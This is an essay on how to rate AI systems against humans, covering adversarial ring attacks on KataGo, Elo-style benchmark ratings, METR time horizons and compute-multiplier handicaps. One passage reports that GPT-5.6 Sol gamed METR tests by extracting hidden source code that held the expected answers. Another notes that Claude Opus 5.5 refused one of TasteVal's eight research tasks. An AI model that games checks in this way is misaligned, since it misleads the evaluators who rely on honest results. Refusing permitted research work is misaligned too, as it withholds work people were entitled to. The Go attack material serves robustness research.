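The table shows how well attackers trained against each network did.

| Defence | Attacker's wins, 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins, 65,536 positions per move | Attacker's training compute, relative to KataGo's or the new program's |
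|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | no figure | 10% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | no figure | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's attacker seems to have needed a lot of computing power relative to the transformer, because the transformer had little training and the attacker's total includes the original attack from 2022. The attacker's training after that original attack took about 73% as much computing power as training the transformer.

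The defences did help. Two further attackers trained against the nine-round network won 81% and 91% of games at 512 positions per move, but only about 5% at 4,096. The network also beat every attacker from earlier rounds. But it was about 110 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo in ordinary play, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

More training of the same kind did not remove the weakness. The May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much training with ring positions as the May 2023 network, but the attackers' win rate at 4,096 positions rose from 47% to 75%. The later attacker had only about 9% more training in total than the earlier one.

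Switching the network design to a transformer did not remove the mistake either. On an 11×11 board, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning a ring position that was lost for White. When the researchers changed a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With four times as much search, the transformer judged the original position correctly. As the program became stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker.

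The ring is probably harder to fix than the flying knife because its size, its location and the shape of the group inside can all vary. Humans see these variations as the same trap, and someone who can beat one version can almost always beat them all, but the networks learned each version more or less separately.

One attack on the December 2023 network worked without a ring, by leading KataGo to give away two stones for no reason when a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did much worse when KataGo searched further.

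Humans can still use the trap against defended networks, but this is now harder. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with one version of the trap against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move. With a larger ring, Pelrine won on the third attempt, at 4,096 positions per move. The transformer was the easiest of these programs to beat.

The reply is right about individual patterns, but the evidence up to 2024 is against it for the ring as a whole. The reply is also partly right that the attack is weak evidence about ordinary games. KataGo's results against professionals who don't use the trap are still valid, and it remains an excellent teacher. But the claim that no human can beat it is false, or at least must be limited to humans who don't know the trap.

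### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's networks have changed a lot since those tests. Its training site announced a large new network on April 8, 2026, and lists it as the strongest with a reliable rating. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and neither side in those games tries to create the ring, so they provide almost no evidence of how well the new network handles it.

If ring positions have stayed in the training data at a similar rate, the newest networks have had about 2.3 times as much training on them as the May 2024 network, based on the amount of data listed for each.

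KataGo also released a transformer network in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that it plays better at about the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to ring attacks. They cite a network combining both designs that was more resistant but still vulnerable.

The win rates from 2024 don't carry over directly to these networks. But judging by earlier defences, a new attacker would probably still find a version of the ring that works, at least when KataGo searches only a few thousand positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring this robustness by the computing power needed to train a successful attacker, as a share of the computing power used to train the program. Games without a handicap can't provide that figure. It is also only an upper limit on the share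 needed, because somebody may find an attack that takes less computing power to train.

### Prepared openings in chess

Players use a milder form of the same approach when they repeat a winning opening against the Leela odds bots or, as Navara did, study a bot's games beforehand.

The operators can respond by changing or varying the moves in the bots' opening book, which takes away a memorised line without any new training. Fischer random removes all memorised openings. Kaufman thinks a human needs about 100 extra rating points in Fischer random, which gives a rough idea of what memorised openings are worth, including the ones that have nothing to do with the bot.

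A prepared opening is also much less reliable than the ring attack in Go. The opening works only if the bot plays the expected moves, and the human usually still has to win the resulting position. A Go attacker can set up the ring in many different positions, and capturing it usually decides the game.

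## Ratings for AI on open-ended work

The rules of chess and Go decide who won, but no rule decides which of two legal memos is better. Some rating systems for language models therefore use a judge who picks the better of two answers, and others use tasks of known difficulty, which a model either completes or fails. The Elo arithmetic works for both, but the meaning of the rating depends on the judge, the tasks, and whether any humans are rated on the same scale.

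### Two answers and a judge

The best-known public arena for language models opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one of the answers before learning which models wrote them. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind Elo, to all the votes.

No humans submit answers, so these ratings have no link to human ability. A rating of 1500 could be far above or far below a professional's level.

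Voters also rarely check the answers. When both answers to an easy request are correct, people can only choose by length, layout and tone. The site's operators try to correct for this by adding such features to the formula, so that the predicted vote depends on the difference in length, for example, as well as the difference in rating. Fitting the formula estimates the effect of length on votes and removes it from the ratings. This works for features a program can count, but not for the appeal of a confident false statement.

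Developers can also try many versions and publish the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a standard error of 10 points, the top one will be overrated by about 20 points on average.

### A professional's work as the anchor

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) rates models against human professionals. It has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public. The tasks cover 44 occupations and are based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Experts compare a model's output with a professional's, say which they prefer, and explain why.

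OpenAI usually reports how often the model's work wins or ties against the professionals' work. The best model at the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached just under 48%, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December. These percentages count a tie as a full win, whereas Elo counts it as half. If a model wins 50 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 30, its win-or-tie rate of 70% would correspond to a lead of 147 Elo points over the professionals. With ties counted as half a point, it scores 60%, which corresponds to a lead of 70.

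The result also depends heavily on the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a win rate of 14% on plain-text tasks and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. If these win rates are treated as expected scores, they place Claude 315 and 14 Elo points below the professionals. OpenAI reported that Claude's strength was in things like slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Appearance may not explain the whole gap, though, because the tasks differ in more than their format.

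Later benchmarks have changed both the anchor and the tasks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reuses GDPval's public tasks in GDPval-AA, where a language model compares the outputs of two other models. When GDPval-AA launched, the firm set the scale by giving an older OpenAI model 1,000 points, so the ratings don't show where professionals stand. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a model's rating depends on the choice of tasks, much as an engine's depends on the choice of opponents.

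The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects, from architecture and video to data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the center, describes three grades: the work fails, meets the standard or exceeds it. Three evaluators grade each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet or exceed the standard.

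Import AI (2026) reports that the best agent's automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic published a result of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This progress was steadier in Elo terms than in percentages. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% is about 350 Elo points in nine months, and the rise to 41.3% is about another 225 in four. The 2.5% figure is shaky because it represents only six of the index's 240 projects. The sampling error on the 41.3% figure is about six percentage points either way.

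The index also has an Elo rating, on which Scale AI fixes the human baseline at 1,000. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, gives the best agent of October 2025, Manus, a rating of 509.9. That is 490 points below the professionals and implies a score of 5.6% against them. But an automation rate of 2.5% would put Manus at least 636 points below them, even if all its accepted projects counted as clear wins. The two measures differ because evaluators produce the Elo rating by comparing two agents' work and judging which is closer to complete and which is better overall, so an agent can gain points without finishing anything a client would accept.

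Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on the automation rate. When almost every project fails, evaluators can agree that often by chance. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. At an automation rate of 41.3%, random graders would agree only about 52% of the time, so measuring agreement again would be much more informative.

### What a rating above the professional means

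If graders preferred a model's work to the professionals' 90% of the time, the model would be about 380 points above the human anchor, but some people might still match it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare the model with one person's work on each task, so the scale doesn't show how much people differ in skill. In chess, thousands of people have ratings, so we know that a player 380 points above an average club member is just a stronger club member. In freelance architecture, nobody knows whether 380 points is the gap between an average architect and a good one or a level that no architect reaches.

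Testers could find out by giving the same tasks to several professionals of different standing and rating them together with the models. A cheaper option is to choose a very strong human as the anchor. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This shows that a model can be above the anchor on one part of a job and below it on another.

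High scores may not predict performance in ordinary jobs either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI later tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. An employee has to know what the organisation wants, which a freelance brief would state.

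### Tasks as opponents

A model can also earn a rating by "playing" against tasks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each task a difficulty b and each test-taker an ability θ on the same scale. The chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If *a* is the same for every task, this is the Elo formula with the task as the opponent. A task with a high *a* sharply separates test-takers just above its difficulty from those just below it. Given enough results, a computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, much as it would estimate the strength of every engine on a rating list.

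The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. Epoch AI set the units by assigning fixed scores to two older models, so again no human is on the scale.

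METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead sets each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current version, which works as follows:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times.
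2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve can be written as

h^β / (h^β + t^β)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with h^β as the model's strength and t^β as the task's strength. The constant β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model that completes 50% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 24-minute tasks has a β of 0.86. For this model, each doubling of task length is like facing an opponent about 100 Elo points stronger, so it should complete about 23% of eight-hour tasks.

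The horizon is the point at which the model is as likely to complete a task as to fail it. It doesn't measure how long the model works. When models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

The time a task takes humans is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length fully captured difficulty, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly every task. Estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results would fit better, but the scale would no longer be in human hours.

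### When tasks outgrow the human baselines

To measure a model's ability, a test needs tasks that the model fails, just as a match needs games that the stronger side loses to measure the gap between the sides. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, and by February 2026 even its expanded suite was nearly saturated, with few tasks left that models failed, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

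The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours measured on this suite is unreliable.

A more extreme case is GPT-6 Astra when it has to answer without first writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at 7.2 hours, but the interval runs from 13 minutes to infinity because the model scores at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks used. The interval has no upper limit for the same reason that winning all of 100 games puts no upper limit on a player's Elo rating.

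METR has since added longer tasks. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to press coverage of the results, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase per year.

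On longer tasks, human performance again becomes hard to measure. Timing several experts on a month-long task is expensive, so testers often have to estimate the time, as Cotra points out for the longest tasks in the earlier suite. Any error in those estimates carries over to the measured horizon. If the estimates for week-long tasks are 50% too high, a measured horizon of 40 hours should be about 27 hours.

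METR averages the measured times of successful attempts only, so if just the quickest experts finish a very hard task, it looks easier than it is. METR still thinks its times are too long overall, because contractors lack the background that an employee would have.

AI models have begun to solve mathematical problems that no human had solved, so there is no human completion time by which to measure their difficulty. Testers could still rank these problems by how many models solve each one, just as engine rating lists continue past the best human, but a figure like "300 hours" would then be an extrapolation.

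Cheating adds another uncertainty. METR (2026) reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs where the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. A chess engine has no comparable way to win without playing well, although KataGo's first attacker did something similar in Go by exploiting a scoring rule.

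### Programming contests

In programming contests, people and models can work on the same problems, and automatic tests check whether each solution is correct. The site Codeforces rates contestants with the Elo formula, counting each one as having beaten everyone who finished below them. A model's rating on this scale can therefore be compared with those of many thousands of people.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) estimated a Codeforces rating of 2724 for its model o3 from simulated past contests. That was higher than 99.8% of contestants but far below the best human rating, which had passed 4,000 in late 2024. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 4,000 would finish below o3 about once in 1,500 contests. The percentile makes o3 look closer to the best human than it was, because percentiles compress the top of the human range, where ratings differ most.

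Models caught up soon afterwards. In July 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the optimisation final held by the Japanese site AtCoder, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems of the university programming world finals, where the best human team solved 11.

Once a model always finishes first, its contest rating can't be determined, just as an engine's rating can't be if it wins every game. Solving all 12 problems in a 12-problem contest also doesn't show how many harder ones the model could have solved.

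AtCoder's optimisation contests avoid that ceiling. Contestants get a problem, such as planning a route, that nobody can solve perfectly in the time allowed, and they look for the best solution they can find. A model can therefore keep improving its score after passing every human. Its margin over the best human then works like the points in Go and has the same drawback, since nobody knows how much skill an extra 5% represents.

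### When the judge can't tell

Automatic tests can check a program, but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research, and found that human experts are not very reliable judges either.

Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. When a researcher felt strongly confident in a revised judgment, colleagues who had not been in the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

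Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' results were consistent with guessing. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

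With only 92 pairs, the model's 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and more in practice because many pairs share a proposal. Still, the gap between the model and the experts is probably real. One cause is that models give too much weight to the question a proposal was written to answer. When the researchers removed that question, the models' accuracy on 18 pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points.

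A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objects that neither side had a fair chance. The humans spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and could not search the web. The objection seems right for the humans, since 17% of their disagreements came from a misreading by one researcher. But more time would not settle all of their disagreements, because another 23% came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% from different views on what matters in a proposal.

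Judges like these shrink the measured gap between two models. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer with probability q, whatever the pair, and model A gives the better answer with probability p. A's measured win rate is then

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Even if A is better every time, it can't win more than a share q of the votes. The table shows the lead each judge would measure.

| True lead (Elo points) | Judge right 90% of the time | Right 77% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
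|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 53 | 19 |
| 200 | 154 | 100 | 36 |
| 400 | 272 | 165 | 57 |
| 800 | 367 | 205 | 69 |
| No limit | 382 | 210 | 70 |

More votes make the compressed figure more precise but don't correct the compression. Measuring the gap through a ladder of intermediate models, each close in strength to the next, helps somewhat. With the 77% judge, a true gap of 400 points is measured as 212 if it is split into four steps of 100, and as 165 if the two models are compared directly.

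If testers knew q, they could reverse the formula. If a judge who is right 77% of the time picks A in 60% of comparisons, A was really better in 69% of them, a lead of about 135 points instead of 70. If the judge were right only 70% of the time, the lead would be about 190. The correction is very sensitive to q, which testers can't measure without knowing the right answers.

They can measure how often judges agree, but this differs from how often judges are right. Two judges who are each right 87% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, agree 77% of the time. So TASTE's 77% could come from quite good judges, or from worse ones who share the same misconceptions.

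Real judges are also least reliable when both answers are beyond their own ability, though they easily tell a competent answer from a hopeless one. The compression is therefore worst at the top of the scale, where a measure of superhuman ability needs to work. Two models far better than the judge could look equal, or the one with the more pleasing style could win.

The same problem affects the interpretation of TASTE itself. If the researchers' labels are right 87% of the time, a model with perfect judgment would score 87%, and a worse model trained to imitate the researchers could beat it. A model with no insight should get half the pairs right, so a score clearly below 50% suggests that the model has a consistent preference the researchers don't share, or that it was unlucky. I see no strong reason to think that GPT-6.2 Astra is a better judge than the researchers, but the benchmark alone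 can't rule it out.

Later events could provide a better measure. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations to measure how much it helped its field. Citations are also noisy and depend on fame and fashion, but a model can score above the experts on such a test by predicting better than they do.

### Finding errors without a judge

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can sometimes still tell that two answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use this to test models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They ask a model several questions whose answers have to be consistent, and count how often the answers conflict.

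In chess, once neither side can castle, a position and its mirror image are equally good. If an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in one and 40% in the other, at least one estimate must be wrong by 15 percentage points or more. A tester can find this error without evaluating the position. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela, although far stronger than any human, sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions.

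The researchers also tested tasks that nobody can grade yet, or perhaps ever. GPT-4's forecasts of sports records didn't move steadily in one direction over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures such contradictions by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. Someone could sell it a bet on each party that pays $1 if that party wins, for 60 cents apiece. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, guaranteeing a profit of at least 20 cents. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known.

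TASTE has a similar result. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose preferences changed most agreed least with the researchers. Both findings suggest that consistency can be an early sign of accuracy. But they come from models that people could still check, and the link may be weaker for models that are better than their judges.

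A model can pass the checks and still be inaccurate, so passing proves much less than failing. A forecaster that gives every yes-or-no question a probability of 50% is useless, but it never contradicts itself when a question is reversed. Developers could also train a model to be consistent without making it more accurate. A mirror test would probably miss KataGo's mistake with the ring, because KataGo misjudges rings in many positions and would tend to be wrong about both the original and the mirrored position.

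Consistency checks therefore give a lower bound on a model's errors, as an attacker's win rate does in Go. They can show that a model with a very high rating still makes mistakes, but the number of mistakes doesn't measure how much stronger the model is than the best human.

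## Unequal budgets: handicaps for AI on open-ended work

On open-ended work such as a legal memo, where there is no knight to remove as in chess, testers can handicap an AI model by giving it less time, computing power or information than the professional it competes with. They can then look for the point where the two do equally well. A few studies have come close to this, though most gave both sides the same budget. In the best result so far, one model was about a factor of two ahead of good human researchers, on tasks that suit it.

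### Four conditions for a handicap

A missing knight or a handicap stone can measure strength because it meets four conditions:

1. It comes in steps, from clearly too small to clearly too large.
2. A larger handicap always hurts the side that gives it.
3. The organisers fix its size before the contest, and both sides know it.
4. The task stays the same. Chess without one knight is still chess.

The second condition can fail even in chess, where cutting Leela's ordinary search from 20,000 positions per move to 800 improved its results at queen odds.

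The table applies the conditions to six handicaps an AI model could give a person. A language model reads and writes in word fragments called tokens, so a token limit restricts how much it can think.

| Handicap | In steps? | Does more always hurt the model? | Fixed in advance? | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less time | Yes | Not if the model finishes early anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer tokens | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
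| Less computing power for experiments | Yes | Usually, unless further experiments add nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer tools | Only a few | Not if the model can do without the tool | Yes | Not always |
| Less information | Rarely equal ones | Usually | Yes | Often not |
| More people on the human side | Yes | Not if the people get in each other's way | Yes | Partly, since they also have to coordinate |

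Team size is easiest to interpret if the experts work separately and submit only their best result. If each expert has a chance p of beating the model, independently of the others, and a reliable test picks the best result, a team of k wins with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 10%, seven experts win 52% of the time, so the break-even handicap is about seven people. A real team could do better by dividing the work, or worse by spending too much time on coordination.

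Computing power for experiments meets the conditions best, at least in fields such as machine learning, where people learn mostly by running experiments. Testers can set it almost as precisely as they can set the number of playouts in Go.

### Equal budgets, but of different lengths

The size of the time budget can change which side scores higher. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, gave human experts and AI agents the same seven problems in machine-learning research. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

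The agents progressed quickly at first and then slowly, while the people gained more from extra hours. A test with only the two-hour budget would have shown a large lead for AI, while a test with only the 32-hour budget would have shown a large lead for humans. Those agents are now long out of date, but choosing a budget is still a problem.

METR (2026) describes each person or agent by a function s(x), the score reached after spending x. If the curves for people and agents cross, METR calls the budget where they cross the expenditure horizon. Agents give better value below this budget and people above it.

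The same curves also show the break-even handicap. Suppose an expert scores 60 after $8,000 of work, and an agent first reaches 60 after $400. The agent can then give odds of 20 to 1 in money. The odds may be quite different at another budget, because the curves have different shapes.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder's *metr introduces a new metric*, some models reached expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole competition. By METR's estimate, an agent therefore beat people on cost only for about the first 1% of improvement. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.8, and later models may do much better.

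### How TasteVal measures research skill in computing power

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of models against people. It is designed to measure experimental research taste, which is how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model or person under test describes each experiment in words but never writes code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the results. Each run can use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours, with one experiment running at a time. The researchers recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on their subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and gave them the same budget and coding agent.

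Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the compute multiplier as follows:

1. They record how a run's score on a hidden test rises with the chip hours used.
2. They take the final score of whichever run ends lower, the model's or the expert's.
3. They look up when the better run first reached that score. The weaker run counts as having used all 40 hours.
4. They divide the expert's hours by the model's.
5. They take the geometric mean over a model's runs on each task, usually six, and then over the tasks. In a geometric mean, a result of 2 and a result of 0.5 cancel out to 1.

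If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If the model instead finishes with a score that the expert passed after 4 hours, its multiplier is 4 / 40 = 0.1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final result (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

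A multiplier of 2.3 means Opus 5.5 would typically reach the best expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% interval for the multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to about 35 hours down to 9. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so its result covers the other seven. Scoring everyone on only those seven gives a multiplier of 2.25.

The human experts in this comparison are strong but not the best in the world. There were 24 experts for eight tasks, so the top human attempt on each task is the best of about three people. Jaffe and Sherburn compare that attempt with the model's average run instead of its best, which favours the humans.

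The last column of the table scores the final result on a scale where a deliberately weak solution is 0 and the best expert's result is 1, regardless of how much computing power the run used. The differences look much less dramatic on this scale. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 end almost level, although their compute multipliers are 1.6 and 2.3. When scores rise slowly late in a run, a small difference in skill can save many hours. For the same reason, the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final result doubles only every 14.6 months. Neither rate is wrong, but a headline about "three months" needs to specify that it refers to the compute multiplier.

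The multiplier also relies on a rating ladder. Once a model beats the expert's final score, a direct comparison shows only how early it did so, not how far it went past that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare recent models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into human units using models comparable with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. They assume that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score. The ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks, so they estimate it separately for each task. With so few tasks, this variation accounts for most of the uncertainty.

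### Taking things away from the model

Jaffe and Sherburn also ran some of the models with less thinking, different tools or less information, which directly tests the conditions for a handicap.

Varying how much the model thinks came closest to meeting these requirements. Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 1.29 at its highest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 0.58 at low, so its break-even handicap against the best experts was about one step, from the highest setting to medium. This is a real break-even handicap on open-ended work, although the interval for the medium setting, 0.58 to 1.81, contains the estimates for the other two. Making Opus 5.0 think more between experiments raised its efficiency by another 38%, with an interval from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

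Taking away the coding tools made no clear difference. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it described experiments to the coding agent and 0.80 when it wrote and ran everything itself. Using "no programming" as a handicap would therefore have given the experts no clear advantage.

In four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method and the practice scores from the models but not from the experts. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12, a small lead, to 0.54, a clear deficit, though with only four tasks the fall could be chance. The models responded by building their own tests, which the normal version of the task doesn't require, so hiding the score changed the task as well as making it harder. The score is also either hidden or shown, so this handicap can't be adjusted gradually to find the break-even point.

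Even limiting computing power stops working as a handicap once the model has stopped finding improvements. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 hours, against 43% for Claude Fable 5.1, so taking away the last ten hours would not have changed the results of most of these runs. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all the records short at various points from 10 hours onwards, the multiplier of Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4, so the leader stayed the same, unlike in RE-Bench. But these runs had started with a 40-hour budget, and a model or person told at the start that only 10 hours were available might have planned differently.

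Money could combine all of these resources into one handicap. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a run by an expert $9,123, including salary, so the model won while giving odds of about 32 to 1 in dollars. On the four tasks where the researchers plotted scores against spending, the model did better than the experts at lower cost, so the curves never crossed and there was no expenditure horizon. Dollars are an unstable unit, though. In preliminary tests, a small technical change to how the system reused earlier text cut the cost of the model's own work about fivefold without changing its results.

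### When extra resources do not close the gap

In medicine, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians who had the help of reference materials. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Physicians in a separate, earlier Microsoft study, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), had no reference materials and averaged 20% on cases from the same journal, against 85.5% for the system.

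If we treat the cases as opponents, the 2026 scores put the system about 375 Elo points ahead of the physicians on the hard cases and 260 ahead on the emergency ones. Reference materials were much too small a handicap to even the contest on the hard cases. The 2026 study used only one size of handicap, so it can't show how much more help the physicians would have needed. Comparing it with the 2025 study can't show this either, because the physicians were different. A follow-up could give the physicians help from one specialist, then a second, or limit how many tests the system may order.

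The opposite problem appeared when Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new way of training AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They were compared with a recent method by human researchers, which they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

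GPT-5.6 Sol had a multiplier of 0.59 in TasteVal. Taken literally, this means it would need about 1.7 times the experts' computing power to match them. But Epoch AI's result gives no evidence that the extra computing power would have helped it find the missing idea.

The two tests probably reward different things. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found that every component already existed in published work. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined known methods. On such tasks, more experiments help a researcher find the right combination. If the solution needs an idea that the model never produces, the model's score levels off below the target and no compute multiple can raise it that far, as with the chess engines that stop gaining from extra time.

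Epoch AI's comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, though. The human method is a published success, and presumably many other researchers tried to improve training at the same time and failed. A fairer human score would come from a few experts who had the same budget and had not seen the method either. Repeating the test with newer models is also difficult, because two of them had already learned the method in training. Those two did better but still did not fully match it.

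### Language models as reference models

Testers can also compare models without involving people, by measuring how much more computing power an older way of building models would need to match a newer one. To find this compute multiple, they have to train larger versions of the reference model or estimate from many existing models how ability grows with training, whereas with a chess engine they can simply let the engine search longer.

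*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model built with last year's methods would need six times as much training computation to match a new one, and one built with methods from two years ago would need 36 times as much.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a similar rate for one small model. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, which is 31-fold in 22 months, or about 6.6-fold a year. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the contestants tune everything for one model and one target.

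The multiple also depends on the size of the models. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* reports that algorithms introduced between 2012 and 2023 save a larger share of computing power in larger models. A 36-fold efficiency gain at one scale could be 10-fold at a smaller scale and 100-fold at a larger one. The same problem arose in chess, where newer engines are better suited to large computers than older engines are.

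### Perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards. Their suggested measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

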